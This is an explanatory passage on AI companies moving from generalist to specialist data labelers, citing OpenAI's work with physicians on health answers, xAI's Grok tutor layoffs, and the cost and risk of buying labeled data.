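In 2022, OpenAI relied on generalists to train InstructGPT. By June 2026, it had worked with more than 260 physicians on health alone, and they had reviewed over 700,000 model responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). xAI made a similar change abruptly. News outlets reported that in September 2025 it laid off about 500 of the people who trained its Grok model, mostly generalist "AI tutors", and announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Such announcements show that companies want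 specialists, but they don't measure how much a specialist's label improves a model.

Buying the labels is also risky. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer throws out much of the early data and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Buyers have to book mathematics or coding raters weeks in advance, and some data companies have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

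OpenAI reports that its models have become much better at answering health questions. It asked physicians to answer representative questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above those the first group wrote. OpenAI also says that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It attributes the gains to both better models and physicians' work, but gives no comparison with a model trained without that work, so the size of the physicians' contribution is unknown.

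Physicians can still be useful as raters despite the panel's verdict. The Decoder reports that doctors could still improve the answers of models from 2024, while the 2025 models outscored doctors working alone. Both comparisons concern writing answers, which rewards thoroughness and patience. A physician who would write a shorter, less complete answer than GPT-5.5 might still be the only person to notice a dangerous sentence in the model's answer.
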